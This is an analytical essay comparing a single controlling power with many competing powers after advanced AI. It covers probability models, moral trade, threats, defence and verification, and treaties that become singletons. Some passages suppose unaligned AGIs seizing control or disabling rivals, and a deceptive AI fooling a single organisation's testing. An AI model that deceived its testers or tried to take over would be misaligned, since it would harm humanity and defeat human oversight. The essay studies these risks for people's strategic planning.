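Dividing control among several powers makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average. Suppose a singleton has a 60 per cent chance of being good, and so does each of ten powers, independently. Predictability helps a lot on an easygoing moral view. If two good powers in ten could provide nearly everything that matters, the chance of a very good future would be 99.8 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under a singleton. But on a view that one realm of torment spoils the whole future, all ten powers must be good, and a singleton is about a hundred times as likely to succeed.

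The ten powers must also be independent. If they all use AIs with the same hidden flaw, they may fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two, ten powers reduce the spread of outcomes no more than two independent ones would.

The average rises above 60 per cent only if good powers correct bad ones, outlast them or trade with them. If 30 per cent of bad powers reform because of their neighbours and 5 per cent of good ones become corrupt, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 69 per cent. Differences in growth can matter even more. Over 1,000 years, the good powers' share of resources rises from 60 to 80 per cent if their resources grow 0.1 per cent a year faster than the bad powers', and falls to 36 per cent if the bad powers have that advantage instead.

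A single aggressive power can reverse the gain. Suppose that a quarter of bad powers want to conquer the rest. The chance that at least one of the ten powers wants to do so is 65 per cent. If conquest follows in half of those cases and leaves nothing of value, the expected value falls from 60 to 42 per cent. If defences stop 19 in 20 would-be conquests, it falls only to 58 per cent.

A shared catastrophe can do more harm than conquest. Suppose each power has a 1 per cent chance per century of causing a disaster that kills everyone, perhaps by releasing an engineered disease. A singleton no more careful than the others would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding this for 1,000 years, compared with 37 per cent for ten powers. The expected value is then 54 per cent with one power and 22 per cent with ten.

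The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply similar reasoning to AI in a draft paper on the "polarity problem", their term for whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler, whereas if many AGIs survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider the second outcome safer, because a minority of allies might be enough to protect people. Humans might also form coalitions with unaligned AIs, as small states join alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

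The argument depends on how many aligned AGIs people need as allies. With ten AGIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 per cent, but the chance that at least three are is only 7 per cent, which is worse than the odds with a single ruler. In a very large population, almost exactly a tenth will be aligned. Humanity would then be fairly safe if it needed only a twentieth to be aligned, but in serious trouble if it needed a fifth.

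### Trade between moral views

Good powers might also improve the outcome by bargaining. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it. Even direct opponents can trade. Two people who plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign could give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

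Powers that want different parts of the universe could gain much more from bargaining. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes one group that wants a pleasant, familiar utopia and another that wants as much wellbeing as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way, and the second could have all the other galaxies within reach.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose power A would get 90 per cent of what it wants from the Milky Way and 10 per cent from all other galaxies combined. Power B values each galaxy by its resources, so the Milky Way provides only about one part in 20 billion of what B wants. At first, each owns half of everything.

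| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps half of everything | 50% | 50% |
| A takes the Milky Way and B takes the rest | 90% | Almost 100% |

Even a weak power can do well from such a trade. If A began with only 1 per cent of everything, it could give B a tiny part of its distant territory in return for the rest of the Milky Way. B would still gain, and A would go from getting 1 per cent of what it wanted to getting about 90 per cent.

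Some things can't be divided, such as the decision whether to take the Sun apart for its energy. Ord suggested that in such cases the parties could hold a lottery, or one side could get its way and compensate the other.

He thought the main practical obstacle was trust. Each side must know that the other is keeping its promise. Inspections, repeated dealings and deposits that a cheat would forfeit all help with this. Each side must also know that the other would not have done the same thing without a deal. Paul, for example, might have been about to give up meat anyway. Contracts cannot solve this second problem, and it gets worse the longer an agreement lasts, because nobody can say what the other side would otherwise have done decades later. This seems a serious difficulty for treaties over galaxies. Power B could announce a plan to strip the Milky Way for materials just so that A would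 offer it something to stop.

### When trade secures most of the value

In the series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill asked whether trade could produce a mostly great future if only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, came to hold the correct moral view and acted on it.

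They gave several reasons for optimism about bargaining. Groups will probably continue to differ in which resources they want, where and how soon they want them, and how much risk they will accept. Superintelligent advisers could look for good bargains with almost no effort and might make contracts impossible to break. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two groups at once. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

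Trade achieves much less when both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other, although their views look similar. Either could trade more easily with a group that wanted to protect nature.

If the correct view is of this resource-hungry kind, the result depends mostly on how much its supporters own before any trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guessed that, at the time of the bargain, altruists will be roughly ten times as common among people whose wants grow in proportion to resources as in the whole population. If one person in 100 is altruistic, altruists would make up about a tenth of that group. They may also disagree among themselves, so the correct view could have a much smaller share.

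The number of powers matters less than how many people have a say within them. Suppose that one person in 1,000 holds the correct view. If dictators chosen at random rule ten powers, the chance that any of them holds it is about 1 per cent. If millions of people each controlled some resources, many of them would almost certainly hold it. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentrated power as a major obstacle to reaching a good future through trade. Majority rule can be another, because a majority may ban something that matters little to it but enormously to a minority.

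### Threats

A power can also gain by threatening to do what another power hates. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carried out a threat.

Threats that powers do carry out could be far worse. Let t be the share of all resources that go into carrying out threats, and let each unit of harm count w times as much as a unit of good. If the remaining resources all go to good uses, the total value is

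(1 − t) − wt.

In a note to the series, MacAskill estimates w at about 4 to 10, after allowing for moral uncertainty. With w at 10, the future loses more than half its value once t passes 4.5 per cent, and becomes worse than nothing once t passes 9 per cent. With w at 4, those limits are 10 and 20 per cent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill considered how different moral views would judge a world with trade, assuming that powers spend a small but significant share of resources on carrying out threats.

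| If the correct moral view holds that ... | Mostly great future with some threats | Without threats |
|---|---|---|
| value has an upper limit, harm is subtracted from good first, and harm does not count much more than good | Likely | Likely |
| the same, but harm counts much more than good | Unlikely | Likely |
| good and harm have separate totals, and good has an upper limit | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | Likely |
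| value grows in proportion to resources | Uncertain at best | Still doubtful, unless one use of resources can satisfy several views |

They concluded that trade and compromise are a more realistic route to a mostly great future than nearly everyone coming to agree. But they also thought threats could take away most of the value of such a world or make it worse than extinction. They recommended preventing threats even if that requires considerable sacrifice, and giving a small share of resources to the holders of any view that this would satisfy.

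A singleton could stop its subjects from threatening one another, which is one of the better arguments for having one. Independent powers would all have to accept a law against threats and be able to enforce it. Moorhouse and MacAskill were not sure that everyone would accept such a law or that it would be stable.

### Many AIs or one

Supporters of a world with many AIs argue that it allows trial and error. If the first powerful AI has bad aims but cannot take over, people can study what went wrong and build the next one better. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have designed a way to align the language models of the following decade, but developers later found methods that worked fairly well by practising on weaker systems. Developers who are a few months behind also have less reason to neglect safety if coming second means losing some customers rather than the whole future.

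These advantages last only while no AI can take over. Precautions that stop a bad AI from seizing control would also stop a good AI from removing bad ones. Competition might also gradually favor AIs that care less about people. The case for trial and error is strongest when a society can survive its mistakes.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, sets out the risks on both sides. Many independent AI powers could spread the means to make biological weapons, live in constant fear of a takeover, or get stuck in arrangements that suit none of them. Some people also favour a single project because they think the United States could use its present lead to spread Enlightenment values worldwide but may soon lose the chance.

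A single organisation in control of AI could make the wrong values permanent, stagnate, or become a target for theft and sabotage. People would compete fiercely for its top positions, which would favour the ruthless. It would probably test its AIs less thoroughly than many outside critics would, so a deceptive AI might fool it more easily. If it seemed likely to succeed, rivals with nuclear weapons might attack while they still could.

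The danger of a pre-emptive attack seems especially important because it arises even if the future controller would be good. The essay also claims that, historically, rule from a single centre has been accompanied by totalitarianism and genocide more often than divided power has. This is weaker evidence, since every past tyranny was one state among several. The essay concludes only that many powers might be safer overall and that this possibility deserves much more study.

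### Making defence cheaper than attack

A balance of power can last only if an attacker usually fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for two AGIs. Let AT be the time the first needs to prepare a crippling attack, DT the time the second needs to prepare a defence, and LT the second one's lag in development. The first AGI can disable the second if

AT < LT + DT.

Defence must therefore be faster than attack by more than the length of the lag. In one of their examples, an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, which gives the attacker a chance of only about 0.3 per cent. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, success is almost certain. (The model does not fix the unit of time, so days are only an illustration.)

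Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought the default conditions might well favour the attacker. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness the defender has missed. But a defender with enough resources can find and repair nearly all of its weaknesses, so heavy spending by both sides may eventually favour defence.

Adding more powers also helps defence, because an attacker must divide its efforts and beat every opponent. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of beating each of nine opponents would have only a 13 per cent chance of beating them all, if the results were independent. An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself, because a hidden rival might strike while the AGI is preparing its own attack. These effects make a lasting balance more likely, but only if the other powers exist before the leader is ready to attack.

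Weaker powers can combine against a leader, as European states did against Louis XIV and Napoleon. In ancient China, several states also allied repeatedly against Qin, but their alliances broke down, and by 221 BC Qin had conquered all its main rivals.

### Agreements that powers can check

Powers that cannot see one another's weapons have to assume the worst. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose a decentralised system of automated watchers that would monitor advanced nanotechnology and one another. They would reveal nothing to people unless they detected something on a list agreed in advance. Everyone could inspect the design, and all the powers would deploy it at the same time so that none gained an advantage. If a watcher malfunctioned, the others would act against it immediately.

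The proposal needs computers that nobody can secretly take over. Peterson and colleagues argue that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, such as giving each part of a program access only to what it needs. But the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations. They suggest growing secure systems alongside the old ones until the old ones become obsolete, as mainframes did when personal computers spread. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives a working example, an operating-system core called seL4. Mathematicians have proved that it keeps its parts separate, and autonomous vehicles that used it withstood a hacking test by the US military's research agency.

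AI could make other agreements easier. Personal AIs could find trading partners, negotiate terms and check that each side complied. Programs that can read one another's code might cooperate where people would find it too risky, because each could verify in advance how the other would respond. A power could still show inspectors one program and run another, so this works only if inspectors can also check what the machines are running.

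### Preventing a runaway leader

One country could upset the balance without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy where AI can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. In the essay's simple model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has the size

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

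at time t, where k is the same for every country. Take two economies that start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and neither trade nor copy each other's inventions. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, it produces 86 per cent of the total. When it has grown a hundredfold, it produces 98 per cent.

If the other countries trade among themselves, a would-be leader must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise could raise the share of the country leading in AI from a quarter to about 70 per cent.

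The strongest objection is that other countries can copy what the leader invents. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and much of the new machinery would come from foreign factories. The essay concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In a comment on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argued that leaks would largely stop once AIs did all the secret research, because no human employees would be left to talk or spy. If so, even a small country with a long enough head start might succeed if others did not attack it or cut off its trade.

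Members of a winning group would have a reason to hesitate before leaving the others behind, because they could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding promise might overcome this fear. A single country would not have this fear, because its government could stop any region from breaking away.

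A country could use space to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead after others copied its technology. Peterson and colleagues suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. They propose this mainly so that people still have an income if AI makes their work worthless, but the rights, if somebody enforced them, would also stop the first country into space from taking everything.

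### When a treaty becomes a singleton

Any system that can do all of this begins to resemble the singleton it was supposed to replace. Bostrom's test for a singleton is whether it can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxes and territory. Even a set of rules might meet that test if it coordinated the whole world's behaviour.

| Arrangement | Can it overrule any member? | Does it control taxes and territory? | Is it a singleton? |
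|---|---|---|---|
| Powers that only deter one another | No | No | No |
| An arms treaty that members may leave | No | No | No |
| A permanent arms ban that machines enforce | Yes, on weapons | No | Borderline |
| The same ban, with shared taxes and a binding division of space | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty belongs in the second row, since a member can withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. A treaty against weapons that could destroy civilisation would have to prevent members from withdrawing and then building them.

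The network of watchers that Peterson and colleagues propose belongs at least in the third row. They write that it would maintain "an effective monopoly of force" and enforce rules against coercion. If it only stopped attacks, it might be too limited to count as a singleton, for the same reason that a universal rule against theft would be. If it also enforced rights to space, it would decide the ownership of nearly all resources, and it would probably qualify even though no single person or government ruled.

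A singleton of this kind need not have all the disadvantages on Bostrom's list, since people could still compare its member countries and move between them, as they could under an authority that only controlled weapons. But nobody outside the treaty could correct it. If it allocated resources unjustly or its watchers shared a flaw, the whole civilisation would suffer.

The members could correct such faults if they kept control of the rules. Suppose again that ten members each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being good, and that good and bad members always vote in opposite ways.

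| Votes needed to change the treaty | Chance that good members can change it | Chance that bad members can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Six of ten | 63% | 17% |
| Eight of ten | 17% | 1.2% |

A single ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being bad, and under either rule the bad members are much less likely than that to gain control. The stricter rule is better if the treaty is sound from the start, but it would usually prevent good members from repairing a bad treaty. These chances also depend on members being able to vote freely. A country that relied on a stronger neighbour for its AI or defence might have to vote as that neighbour wished, and a few such countries could give one power control of the treaty.
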